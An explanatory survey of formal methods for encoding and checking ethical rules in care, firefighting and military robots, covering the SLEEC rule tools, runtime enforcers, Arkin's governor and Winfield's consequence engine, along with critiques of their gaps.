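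The last two rows of the table give level 2 evidence, because the tool compared the rules with a model of each machine's software. The dressing robot's failure occurs when a user has fallen and agreed to a support call, and the dressing is then abandoned. The design required the call to go through within 60 seconds, but the rule for abandoned dressing blocks support calls for two minutes to give the user a chance to agree to another attempt. A domain expert judged the 60-second deadline too strict, and the researchers relaxed it. The tool found the conflict but could not determine which requirement to change, and another expert might have shortened the two-minute wait for a user who has fallen.

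The language limits how ethical rules can be written. A prohibition must have a time limit, because a permanent one would disable the capability altogether, so "never give a patient someone else's tablet" has no direct translation. A response also cannot combine two events, but the curtains rule requires the robot to both refuse and explain. Experts had to replace phrases such as "in a few minutes" with numbers, which is probably an advantage.

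Checking the rules also takes time. With the original deadlines, a large server completed all the checks on the 21 dressing-robot rules in less than 40 minutes. With deadlines eight times longer, the redundancy check had not finished after six hours, because each extra second multiplies the number of possible combinations of sensor readings.

### Checking the whole set

Three or more rules can also conflict even when no two of them do. Suppose a care robot must tell either the nurse or the daughter about a fall, must not disturb the nurse at night, and must not call the daughter, because the patient has forbidden it. Any two of these rules are compatible, but after a fall at night the robot cannot obey all three.

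LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool for people writing such rules, can find problems of this kind because it checks all the rules together. According to *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), the software translates the rules into a form of first-order logic, which can describe objects and times as well as true-or-false statements. A satisfiability checker then searches for a situation that meets a given set of formulas. To test whether a rule is redundant, for example, the tool searches for a situation that breaks this rule while obeying all the others. If no such situation exists, the others already imply the rule. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) explains how the proof that no such situation exists can help the writers, since its steps identify the clauses responsible. The experts who tried the pairwise tool had asked for better explanations like these.

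The tool checks rules for five faults. A rule has a vacuous conflict if triggering it always creates a conflict, and a situational conflict if the conflict arises only in particular circumstances. The other three faults are redundancy, over-restrictiveness (the rules prevent the system from doing its job) and insufficiency (the rules still allow something the writers wanted to prevent). *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends resolving conflicts before checking for the last two faults, because those checks exclude situations that lead to a conflict.

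Insufficiency is the most useful of these checks for ethics because it tests more than whether the rules agree with each other. It could have shown that the medicine robot's norms allowed a patient to feel ill for an hour without anybody knowing, but only if the designers had thought to list that as a concern.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) uses both approaches on rules for ALMI, an assistive robot, and treats them as complementary. The process models are suited to finding timing problems between pairs of rules, and LEGOS is suited to finding faults in the whole rule set.

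Neither approach can detect on its own that two experts have given one capability two names. The 2024 work on large language models addresses this by having a model propose relations between capabilities that people usually take for granted, for example that calling an ambulance is a way of calling for help. The logical checker then uses those relations as additional premises. Dividing the work this way seems sensible, but a wrong relation can lead the checker to wrong results. If the model treats "tell the carer" and "call an ambulance" as the same event, the checker may report a conflict that does not exist or flag a necessary rule as redundant.

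### Rules that agree but that no robot can follow

Engineers use NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) for aircraft, robots and medical devices. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes how users fill in a structured English sentence, which the tool translates into temporal logic, a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually". *SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) extends the tool to accept SLEEC rules. On the nested reading, a rule with n exceptions becomes n + 1 ordinary FRET requirements, one for each possible response. The extension does not yet support "otherwise".

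Its main benefit is FRET's realizability check. A set of requirements is consistent if all of them can be true together in some situation, but it is realizable only if some system could meet them whatever its surroundings do. In the paper's example, a nursing home forbids its robot to open a window when it is freezing outside, and a SLEEC rule requires the robot to open the window when a dressed resident asks. These requirements are consistent because both can be met if no one asks while it is freezing, but they are not realizable because the robot can't prevent a dressed resident from asking then.

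Mirani and colleagues repair the SLEEC rule by applying it only when the temperature is above the threshold, and the rule set then passes the check. But if a resident asks for the window to be opened on a freezing day, the repaired rule doesn't apply, so the robot has no duty even to explain why the window stays shut.

The tool also generated 13 test cases from this example, each a sequence of inputs with an expected result. Tests like these could provide level 3 evidence if somebody ran them on a real robot.

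A robot also has to work out its duties while it is operating. Troquard and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, so it may take exponential time in the worst case. Mirani and colleagues avoid this by restricting the rules, which they translate into Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from tables of facts. In their test, a laptop calculated the obligations for a million residents and ten million rooms in about 12 seconds. Adding rules slowed it down much more than adding residents, with up to 1,000 rules taking just under 15 minutes. The restricted rules cannot contain deadlines, so the medicine robot's 30-minute wait would have to be handled separately. Mirani's version of FRET produces both temporal logic and Datalog from one rule, and the Datalog program can also report a violation when an obligation arises and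 the required action is not observed. De Sanctis and colleagues execute SLEEC rules on a robot.

### What the rules leave out

Townsend and colleagues hold that moral principles have exceptions and that SLEEC rules can express them with "unless". When the care home learned about the dizzy patient, it could add an "unless" clause without rewriting its principles. This is a reasonable reply to critics of rule-based ethics, who object that a handful of conditions cannot capture everything that matters morally in a situation.

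The reply works for details that someone has noticed and the robot can sense. The new clause depends on the robot recognising that "it made my head spin" is a report of illness. "Highly distressed" is harder to recognise, since the robot may have to infer it from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice, and then reduce the result to yes or no. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes using fuzzy logic instead, in which a condition can be partly true. Distress then doesn't have to begin at an exact heart rate, but the robot must still either open the curtains or leave them closed, so somebody has to decide how much distress is enough.

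People still have to choose between the underlying values when they add exceptions to a rule. Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, give the example of promoting safety at the expense of autonomy.

A set of rules can pass a consistency check and still be bad. For example, "Never open the curtains for anyone" conflicts with nothing if it is the only rule. Troquard and colleagues therefore call for a comprehensive ethical review of the entire system, in addition to their formal work.

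A rule can pass every check and still fail to express what its writers intended. The dressing robot has a rule that it must call support within a minute if the user falls, "unless not assentToSupportCalls unless emergency". Getir Yaman and colleagues explain this as requiring the user's consent except in an emergency. But the second exception specifies no response, and in their language an exception without a response removes the duty without replacing it. Read literally, the rule requires no call in an emergency, even if the user wants one. Reading the second exception as nested inside the first would restore the duty for a user who consents, but not for one who has refused. The rule's writers could fix it by adding "then SupportCalled" after "emergency". Nothing prompted the tool to suggest this, and it confirmed that the robot's design satisfied the rule as written.

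## Can a run-time enforcer keep a robot within its ethical rules?

A rule set that passes every check still needs software to apply it while the robot is working. Earlier SLEEC tools only support writing and checking rules, so De Sanctis and colleagues built SLEEC@run.time to apply them. Their example is a humanoid robot that coaches patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. It leads exercise sessions, counts repetitions with its camera, brings meals that fit each patient's diet, and receives heart rate, activity and glucose readings from a smartwatch. It has nine rules with 23 clauses in all, including one rule on requests for a patient's medical data and another on patients who ask for food between meals.

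### Three regions of states

De Sanctis and colleagues start from a state space, Σ, which contains every ethically relevant state of the robot and its surroundings. A criterion, θ, which in practice comes from the SLEEC rules, separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour and so divides Σ into three regions.

In the ethics-respectful region, no rule applies. In the ethics-critical region, the conditions of at least one rule are true, so the robot has an obligation, and carrying it out returns the system to the respectful region. In the ethics-disregarding region, the behaviour is unacceptable and the system cannot return from it. A system can end up there because it has no rules, because its rules leave out something important, or because the robot fails to carry out an obligation.

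A system is "ethics enforceable" if, after any change of state, fulfilling some set of obligations leads back to the respectful region. The system may therefore leave that region as long as it can return. This differs from the definition used by Schneider and by Basin and colleagues, in which a rule is enforceable if an enforcer can prevent every violation of it. In Cassar's terms, ethics enforceability is closer to adaptation than to strict enforcement.

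The names of the regions imply more than their definitions support. For example, the system can be in the ethics-critical region when nothing has gone wrong. This happens when a patient is ready to start training, because that triggers a rule that the robot must greet her and begin.

The return to the respectful region is more problematic. If a patient is in REM sleep at mealtime, the robot must let her sleep and inform the nurse. After it does so, she is still asleep and not ready to eat, so the rule still applies and the system remains in the critical region. The researchers presumably mean that a rule stops counting once the robot has responded to it. But then any obligation the robot can carry out returns the system to the respectful region, whatever the effect on the patient, and "ethics enforceable" means little more than "able to do what the rules require".

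### From a sensor reading to a task

The enforcer needs the rules in a form it can execute. De Sanctis and colleagues write them as an abstract state machine, a mathematical model of a program in which every instruction has the form "if this condition holds, make these updates". The machine runs all nine rules in parallel at each step, and each rule can activate obligations. Developers can also add statements that must hold in every state, for example that the robot never has to open and close the door at the same time. They can then test the model against these statements with random inputs.

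Suppose a patient who cares about privacy is ready to train, and the room is at 27 degrees. The Monitor collects these facts through the robot's sensors and turns them into conditions such as "too warm", which the model defines as 26 degrees or more. Because a condition has changed, the Enforcer runs one step of the model, which returns an obligation to ask whether the door can stay open. The Executor translates this into tasks, perhaps a spoken question and two buttons on the tablet. Once the robot can safely change what it is doing, its behaviour manager carries out these tasks instead of what it had planned.

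That must have been the intent, but the rule as published, both in the paper and in GSSI Robotics' *Replication Package*, has one more exception, which tells the robot to do nothing if "permission was not asked". A robot that followed this wording would never ask, because the exception applies until it does, and the patient would have to wait for the room to cool down before the session could start. The exception should probably apply when permission *was* asked, since two further rules deal with the patient's answer. The executable model may have the correct version.

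The enforcer also checks less than the one in the medicine example, which read the robot's next proposal and deleted it. The conditions in the nine rules describe the patient, the room, a request or something that has already happened, but never what the robot is about to do. If the main software planned something harmful in a situation that no rule mentions, the enforcer would not intervene. The lack of a check on planned actions also distinguishes it from a governor.

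### A patient with an injured knee

The researchers use the exercise rule, S2, as their main example. During training time, if the patient is not exercising, the robot must show the next exercise after a minute's rest. The rule has three exceptions, in this order. If she did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages her. If it has already encouraged her, it asks on its screen how she wants to proceed. If she has physical problems from the exercises, it suspends the session and alerts the nurse.

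The model uses the nested reading of "unless" that Troquard and colleagues defined, so each exception counts only if all the earlier ones are true:

| Finished the repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem? | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes or no | yes or no | Show the next exercise after one minute |
| no | no | yes or no | Encourage the patient |
| no | yes | no | Ask how she wants to proceed |
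| no | yes | yes | Suspend the session and alert the nurse |

The three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers. Four include a physical problem, but the robot alerts the nurse in only one of those. A patient who completes her squats but hurts her knee on the last one falls into the first row, so the robot shows her the next exercise.

De Sanctis and colleagues intended part of this. They want the robot to respond proportionately, so it encourages a patient first and considers a physical problem only if encouragement fails. This order helps it distinguish pain from a temporary lack of motivation. That explains the second row, although a patient who stopped because of pain may not want to be encouraged. It does not explain the first row, in which the patient was motivated enough to finish.

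They also acknowledge that the rule does not cover severe physical problems, which they say the robot's main program should handle. It makes sense for an emergency response not to depend on a list of ethical exceptions. But this leaves out patients whose injuries are real but not severe. The enforcer's tasks also override those the robot had already planned. If the main program schedules a pause for the injured knee and the enforcer then sends "show the next exercise", the enforcer's task takes precedence, at least as the paper describes the system. The main program would need a way to reject the enforcer's instructions, and the paper does not describe one.

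The other reading of "unless", which gives priority to the last true exception, would send the injured patient to the nurse. But a patient who needed encouragement and then finished her repetitions would be asked how she wanted to proceed instead of moving on, because "already encouraged" would still be true. A better repair is to change the conditions using "or", which the rule language already allows. The first exception would apply when the patient did too few repetitions *or* has a physical problem, and the second when the robot has encouraged her *or* she has a physical problem. Any physical problem would then lead to the nurse, and every other case would stay as it was.

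The mealtime rule has the same structure and arguably a worse gap. By default, the robot reminds a patient who is not ready to eat. There are exceptions if she is asleep, in REM sleep, or at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). Only the last requires the robot to alert the nurse immediately. On the nested reading, that exception applies only to a patient in REM sleep, so if a patient is awake and at risk, the robot reminds her to eat but does not alert the nurse.

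The two readings of "unless" also give the firefighting drone different duties. The drone also appears in an earlier paper on the process behind the system, *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026). One rule there requires the drone to sound its alarm when the camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home, unless the temperature is above 35 degrees, in which case it has no duty. If a fire raises the temperature above 35 degrees and nobody is nearby, the rule does not require the alarm when read in the language of Getir Yaman and colleagues, but it does on the nested reading in the 2026 paper.

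### What 750 correct answers show

To test the system, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases with random values for the conditions in the nine rules, along with the obligations that the rules require in each case. A program on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, sent the conditions to the enforcer and recorded the tasks it returned. The tasks matched the obligations in all 750 cases.

This result is useful for checking the software, because a mistake in translating the rules into the state machine, a lost message or an obligation linked to the wrong task could have produced a mismatch. But the expected answers came from the rules, so the score measures only how well the system follows them. If a test case contained a patient who had finished her exercises and hurt her knee, the system passed by showing her the next exercise. The test therefore cannot justify De Sanctis and colleagues'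 conclusion that the system is effective at enforcing ethical principles.

The test program also simulated the robot's perception and actions. The researchers chose the TurtleBot partly so that its own sensors could not interfere with the simulated conditions. This isolated the enforcer, which they wanted to measure, but did not test whether the robot could recognise a physical problem from what it saw and heard. If a camera miscounted a patient's repetitions, SLEEC@run.time would apply the clause that matched the count, even if it was wrong for the patient. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2026) addresses this gap by extending run-time monitoring to cases where sensors may be faulty and the monitor has incomplete information.

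The tests also did not measure whether carrying out an obligation improved anything. For example, they checked that the robot received the instruction to alert the nurse, but no nurse came in response.

The enforcer is fast enough for a coaching robot. On average, the robot received its instruction 76.1 milliseconds after a simulated condition changed, with a maximum of 104 milliseconds. The rule engine accounted for 1.68 milliseconds of the average, and much of the rest came from passing data between programs. These figures exclude the time the robot needs to finish or abandon what it is doing. A robot arm moving at one metre per second would travel about 10 centimetres in the longest delay, so this design is better suited to deciding what a robot should say or do next than to preventing collisions.

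To test how running time grows with the size of the rule set, the researchers generated 110 artificial rule sets, with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 cases on each. The rule engine's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but was under 300 milliseconds with around 300 clauses. It averaged 15 milliseconds for artificial rule sets about the size of a published 39-rule set for a self-driving car. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for rule sets that people write by hand.

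Where the enforcer runs remains a practical question. Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard designed their method for robots that compute their obligations on board, with limited computing power. In the tests of SLEEC@run.time, the rule engine ran on a workstation and communicated with the robot over Wi-Fi. If the connection failed, the robot would lose its enforcer, and De Sanctis and colleagues report no test of what it would do then.

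They also ran rule S2 on ARI, a humanoid robot from PAL Robotics. ARI displayed exercises, asked the user whether to rest, stop or continue, and suspended the session when the rule required it. This is level 3 evidence for one rule, but the version on ARI lacked an important part, the timing constraints. It therefore did not enforce the one-minute rest in S2, and it would not have enforced the mealtime rule's five-minute limit for waking a patient.

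### Are the rules complete?

The definition of the respectful region assumes that the rule set is complete with respect to the ethical principles of the people involved. When no rule applies, either nothing is wrong or nobody wrote the rule that should have applied. The enforcer computes no obligation in either case, although the first belongs to the respectful region, the best of the three, and the second to the disregarding region, the worst. Under the medicine robot's original norms, the dizzy patient would have waited most of her four hours in a state that the enforcer would have treated as respectful.

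De Sanctis and colleagues write that their analysis tools ensure that the specification is complete, but such tools can examine only the rules they are given. Ethical completeness therefore depends on how people wrote the rules. The researchers followed the method of Townsend and colleagues, who describe it as only a first attempt. The researchers stopped when no new concerns arose, and when that happens depends on who is taking part.

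De Sanctis and colleagues then interviewed four experts and used their suggestions to revise the rules. All four had published on SLEEC methods and worked in areas related to computer science. According to GSSI Robotics, the team chose them partly because they were available and had worked with the team before. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The experts generally judged the rules correct and effective, but they were judging text rather than a robot's behaviour, and none was a patient, a nurse or a physiotherapist. The interviews therefore don't provide level 4 evidence.

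The experts disagreed on some points, including the rule that forbids the robot to share a patient's medical data without her consent. The researchers had linked this rule to autonomy, and two experts agreed, but a third argued that it reflects a legal requirement instead. The researchers sided with the third, which changed the principle attached to the rule but not what the robot does.

One rule the experts added shows why the choice of participants matters. One expert proposed it for a patient who complains of being tired while exercising, and another refined it. The robot must encourage her unless she prefers to exercise in silence, in which case it does nothing. But these patients have diabetes, and tiredness can be a symptom of low blood sugar. The rule does not use the glucose readings that the smartwatch supplies. A diabetes nurse would probably have noticed the omission. The patient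 may still be safe because the robot's main program can alert staff to abnormal readings, but the ethical rules do not provide that protection.

The researchers acknowledge that their rule set may be incomplete and that the system could enter the disregarding region as a result. Once someone notices a missing rule, they can easily add it by uploading a revised model to the enforcer while it is running, without changing the robot's main software.

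### Building the rules into the tasks

*Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the rules into the robot's tasks instead of wrapping an enforcer around the robot, as SLEEC@run.time does. The approach, CO-SLEEC, uses context-oriented programming, in which a developer writes several versions of a function and the program selects one according to the situation. Versions for a particular situation belong to a "layer", which the program can switch on or off.

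For the curtain rule, the developer writes one function with three versions. In the basic version, the robot opens the curtains. In the "undressed" layer's version, it refuses and explains why, and in the "distressed" layer's version, it warns the resident and then opens them. One component monitors the context, and another uses the rules to decide which layer to activate, with at most one active per rule. When the resident asks the robot to open the curtains, it runs the version in the active layer, or the basic version if no layer is active.

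In this design, the correct response is already in place when the request arrives, so no separate enforcer has to override the robot's plans. However, the rules affect only tasks that a developer has written this way. SLEEC@run.time can work with an existing robot if the robot's software provides access to its sensors and accepts new tasks. Both designs need a programmer whenever a new rule requires something the robot has never done before.

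CO-SLEEC also inherits the ambiguity of "unless". Casadei and colleagues write that the active exception is the last one whose condition holds, but their formula also requires every earlier exception's condition to hold. If the patient has finished her squats and hurt her knee, a robot built from the written explanation would alert the nurse, while one built from the formula would show her the next exercise.

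Their short paper describes the design without reporting tests. The full version, *Operationalising Normative Rules in Autonomous Robotic Systems through Context-Oriented Programming* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026), adds two reusable Python libraries. One interprets the rules, and the other connects them to the Robot Operating System, a common software framework for robots. The paper evaluates the approach for correctness, efficiency and maintainability in scenarios with assistive robots. Because the stated aim is to preserve the meaning of the rules, correctness here again means conformance, and testing it requires first deciding whether the words or the formula define that meaning.

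## Can a robot choose well by predicting consequences?

Unlike the enforcer on the diabetes-coaching robot, older robotics designs examine an action before the robot takes it. Some test the action against encoded rules, and others simulate it to predict its consequences.

### Arkin's governor for armed robots

Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated his ethical governor in 2009. Researchers generally credit Arkin's group with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine, according to Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. Arkin named the module after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within set limits. His version sits between the software that plans an armed robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the planner proposes a lethal action, the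 governor takes four steps:

1. It turns sensor data and mission information into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It checks these statements against prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the action.
3. It checks whether at least one rule of engagement requires force. If none does, it blocks the action.
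4. It searches for a weapon and a release position that keep collateral damage acceptable, given how important the target is on a scale from 1 to 5. If it finds none, it blocks the action.

The third step makes this governor stricter than most enforcers, which permit whatever no rule forbids.

The researchers demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone whose planner tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In the other, an enemy convoy was driving near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejected every release position that would have damaged either building and chose one that might kill the people in the taxi. The target had an importance of 2, and the researchers' table allowed low collateral damage at that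 level. They described the table's values as purely hypothetical.

The program followed its rules in both scenarios, but each shows a limitation. In the first, the rule that stopped the attack applied to the place rather than the funeral, so it would not have protected the same mourners in an open field. In the second, the published algorithm starts with the most effective weapon and tries a smaller one only if the damage is unacceptable. It therefore minimises the harm done by the weapon it selects, without checking whether a smaller one could have stopped the convoy and spared the taxi.

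The researchers also assumed that the robot could accurately tell combatants from civilians, which is the hardest part of the task. Dennis and Fisher point out that the scenarios supplied this information in advance. The drone was also simulated, so the results fall short of level 3. Arkin did not know whether the US Department of Defense would use the design. He told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers get little or no feedback after they hand in a finished project.

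### Simulating each action first

Arkin's governor predicts little beyond the damage a weapon would cause. Winfield, Blum and Liu built a robot whose governor, the consequence engine, works mainly by prediction (*Towards an Ethical Robot*, 2014). The engine uses an internal model that simulates the robot and its surroundings while the robot operates.

In their example, a person is walking towards a hole she has not noticed, and a robot is nearby. A tracker supplies the positions and headings of both. The engine then simulates each action open to the robot, assuming the person keeps walking as she is. An evaluator scores the danger of each result, with 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

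| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

Finally, the robot applies a simple rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, it chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for her. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her.

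Winfield and colleagues compare this rule to Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction. They do not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

The rule sets no limit on what the robot gives up. Suppose one action scores 3 for the person and 10 for the robot, and another scores 4 for the person and 0 for the robot. The robot would choose the second and wreck itself to make the person one point safer. That may be right for a cheap robot with nothing else to do, but other people depend on a robot that carries medicine for a whole ward.

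### One in danger, then two

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. One e-puck, A, had the consequence engine. Another, H, stood in for the person. H could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it, but it turned away from obstacles, so A could rescue H by getting in its way.

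The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed. The engine restarted every half second, which left time for about 300 seconds of simulation. Each simulation covered the next 10 seconds, so the engine could compare about 30 actions in each round. Each action was a move to a point on a grid around the hole and the goal. The robot ranked the actions by a weighted sum in which danger to H outweighed progress towards A's own goal. This weighting approximated the if-then rule.

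When A was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When H was also present, A diverted H every time and then continued to its goal. The paper does not state how many runs these two trials included.

In the third trial, a second stand-in, H2, approached the hole at the same time as H and from the same distance. Winfield (2014) reports in a blog post that A saved one of the two in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. In those 14 runs, A had time to save at least one. The videos showed that A would start towards one robot, then turn towards the other, and lose too much time to reach either.

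The engine's lack of memory probably explains both the successes and the failures. Every half second it makes a new prediction from current positions, which corrects earlier errors and helped A intercept H reliably. But it keeps no record of a rescue in progress, so if H and H2 are in almost equal danger, a tiny change in their positions can reverse the ranking and make A turn round. A succeeded in 58% of the runs only because small differences in starting times and positions happened to favour one robot for long enough.

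The researchers deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought ethicists should decide it. That is reasonable for the question of whom to save. But A also needed a way to stick to a choice, and it's hard to think of an ethical view on which saving neither is better than saving one at random. Choosing at random would not have been enough by itself, because the engine would have chosen again half a second later.

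This is level 3 evidence, since real robots ran the system. However, an external tracking system supplied their positions, and the researchers gave A the hole's location. The rescues also depended on H turning away from obstacles. A person looking at her phone might walk into the robot, or step around it and continue towards the hole.

### What a model checker can prove

Thirty-three runs cover 33 sequences of events, whereas a model checker tries to cover every possible sequence. It begins with the system's starting state, finds every state that could come next, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. If it reaches a state that breaks the required property, it can report the steps that led there. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds in every possible run of the model. Researchers write such properties in temporal logic, where □p means that p is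 always true.

Some model checkers examine a program directly instead of a separate description of it. They run the program on a modified virtual machine that goes back to each point where events could have turned out differently and tries the alternatives. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, used such a tool for Java programs. The e-puck's engine was in Python, so they first wrote a new version of it. Their proofs apply to the new version, not the program that controlled the e-puck.

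They also had to replace the arena, because a model checker cannot search infinitely many positions. Their model is a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. At each step the robot can move to any square, and each of two simulated humans has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The model checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fall, because they sometimes do. In some positions, the hole lies between the robot and a human, and the robot cannot get there in a straight line without falling in itself. The researchers therefore proved a narrower property:

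□(danger ∧ path → □¬fallen)

Whenever the robot has information that either of the two humans is in danger and that a safe path to that human exists, that human never falls.

According to a second tool, which calculates probabilities, the first human never falls but the second falls 71.8% of the time. This is consistent with the proof because there was never a safe path to the second human when he needed rescuing. The robot always moved first to the far corner, the nearest safe square to its goal, before it could detect that anyone was in danger. From then on, whenever both humans were in danger, the hole blocked the way to the second. The robot in the model never faced the dilemma in which the e-puck failed, so the proof does not cover it.

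Dennis and colleagues then tested the engine without an arena. They gave it four abstract actions, each able to lead to any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision and the robot in a collision. That allows 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four together, and the model checker checked them all. It proved that the engine selects an action predicted to put the human in the hole only if every other action is predicted to do the same.

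This is good level 2 evidence that the engine applies its priorities correctly, but the property covers only predicted outcomes, so it does not guarantee that people will be safe. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the human will stop before the hole, the engine can choose to do nothing and still satisfy the property. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the whole system can only be as good as its simulator.

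The engine also adds up the danger scores for everyone of the same type, so that the number of people harmed counts. With the scores from the earlier example, three people in minor collisions total 12 and one person in the hole scores 10, so the engine would let one person fall to avoid minor collisions with three. The proof about the four abstract actions would not reveal this, because it treats "human" as a single entry.

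The researchers list other limitations. The engine evaluates an outcome the same way in every context, and cannot accept slight harm to a human to avoid a disaster for the robot. It also simulates only one action at a time, so it cannot detect when a harmless step leads to a position where every next step is harmful.

*Mechanical Conscience* addresses a related weakness, which is that governors and consequence engines judge only single actions or short plans. Its framework assesses a whole course of behaviour and keeps a running total, called "mechanical guilt", of how far that behaviour has departed from what is acceptable. For a medicine robot, this total could reflect the pressure created by eight mild reminders in a morning, even if each is acceptable by itself.

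### Humanoid robots that take orders

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) moved the approach to NAO robots, the humanoid model that the Andersons had used, in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*. They added an "ethical layer" that checks the robot's upcoming action about once a second. It compares at most five destinations, down from about 30. Two are fixed locations, one of them dangerous, and three are points on the human's predicted path. A second NAO played the human and could give spoken orders.

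The layer converts the predicted distance d from the danger, in metres, into a safety value between 0 and 1:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

At 25 centimetres the value is 0.5. The layer treats the human as safe if her value is above 0.75, a level reached at about 36 centimetres. In that case, the action's score is the robot's own safety value, raised if the action follows an order and lowered if it disobeys one. If the human is not safe, the score is just her safety value.

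The researchers ran four experiments and showed five trials of each:

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Its goal is dangerous, and it has no orders | Went to the safe location |
| The human orders it to the dangerous location | Went there |
| The human walks towards danger | Stopped her, then went to its own goal |
| The human walks towards danger after ordering it elsewhere | Stopped her, then followed the order |

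This matches the order of priority in Asimov's three laws: protect people, then obey them, then protect yourself. The formula does not guarantee that order, although Vanderelst and Winfield write that the robot considers its own safety only when this does not lead to harm or disobedience. Suppose one action keeps the human safe but leaves the robot 20 centimetres from the danger, and another leaves the human 30 centimetres from it. If the robot has no orders to follow, the first action scores about 0.38 (the robot's safety value) and the second about 0.62 (the human's). The robot would choose the second and leave the human at risk. The trials did not expose this problem because they covered only four arrangements. A strict ranking would avoid it by comparing the human's safety first and using the robot's only to break ties.

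The layer also reduces needless switching by imposing an action only if it scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best. This prevents small measurement errors from turning the robot round, but does not help it choose between two people in equal danger. The experiments included only one human, and the robot could walk more than twice as fast as her, which made her easier to intercept.

In *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the layer to fix several weaknesses. In the earlier versions, the robot could only choose among the options it was given. The new layer is proactive: it can request more options if none is good enough. It records its reasoning in an "ethical black box", similar to a flight recorder, so that investigators can later find out why the robot acted as it did. It also uses explicit logical rules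 that a model checker can examine. The researchers tried it on NAO robots, with one again standing in for a person.

These rules compare options by the human's distance from danger, the robot's distance from its objective and the robot's distance from danger. In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues argue that each comparison is transitive, meaning that if x is better than y and y is better than z, x is better than z. Otherwise, the robot could prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, and would have no best option. Their proofs assume that comparisons of real-world distances are also transitive, which is a safe assumption for a robot in an arena.

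Simulation works well for distances but not for many ethical concerns. Dennis and Fisher point out that it cannot establish risks to a person's free will and autonomy, and would probably not be enough to judge privacy within a family. A care robot might predict fairly well whether a patient will trip over a rug, but it has no comparable way to predict whether a third reminder will make her feel bullied. It would need other kinds of evidence for that, and might have to ask her.

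### Ranked principles for an aircraft

A robot can also compare plans by the principles they break, without scoring each outcome. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) develops this approach for an unmanned aircraft. Its program is a belief-desire-intention agent, which explicitly stores statements about the world ("beliefs"), goals ("desires") and the plans it has committed to ("intentions"). A model checker can therefore test claims such as "if the agent believes p, it never selects plan q".

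The researchers assume that testing or verification has already made the aircraft's normal behaviour acceptable. The ethical reasoning applies in emergencies that the normal plans do not cover. A planner then proposes new plans and labels each with the principles it would break, such as a rule against hitting people or one of the Rules of the Air. An ethical policy ranks these violations, and the ranking can depend on the context.

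In an invented example, the aircraft loses power and the planner finds three places to land. The policy ranks hitting people as worst, then hitting another aircraft, then breaking the Rules of the Air.

- Landing on a nearby road would hit pedestrians.
- Landing on a runway would hit a parked aircraft.
- Landing in an empty field would require a turn that the Rules of the Air forbid.

The agent chooses the field. If the field turns out to be flooded and the planner withdraws that plan, the agent chooses the runway. In both cases it breaks a principle, but only because every other available plan is worse. This is the main property the model checker proved. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the work that established much the same result for a prototype.

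The proof depends on the planner's labels as heavily as the consequence engine's proof depends on the simulator. If the planner fails to notice the pedestrians, it labels the road as harmless and the agent lands there without violating the proved property. The ranking also leaves out probability. Most people would accept a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a pedestrian if the alternative were certain to destroy a parked airliner, but a policy that only ranks types of violation cannot express this. Dennis and Fisher's 2018 survey lists severity and uncertainty among the field's unsolved problems.

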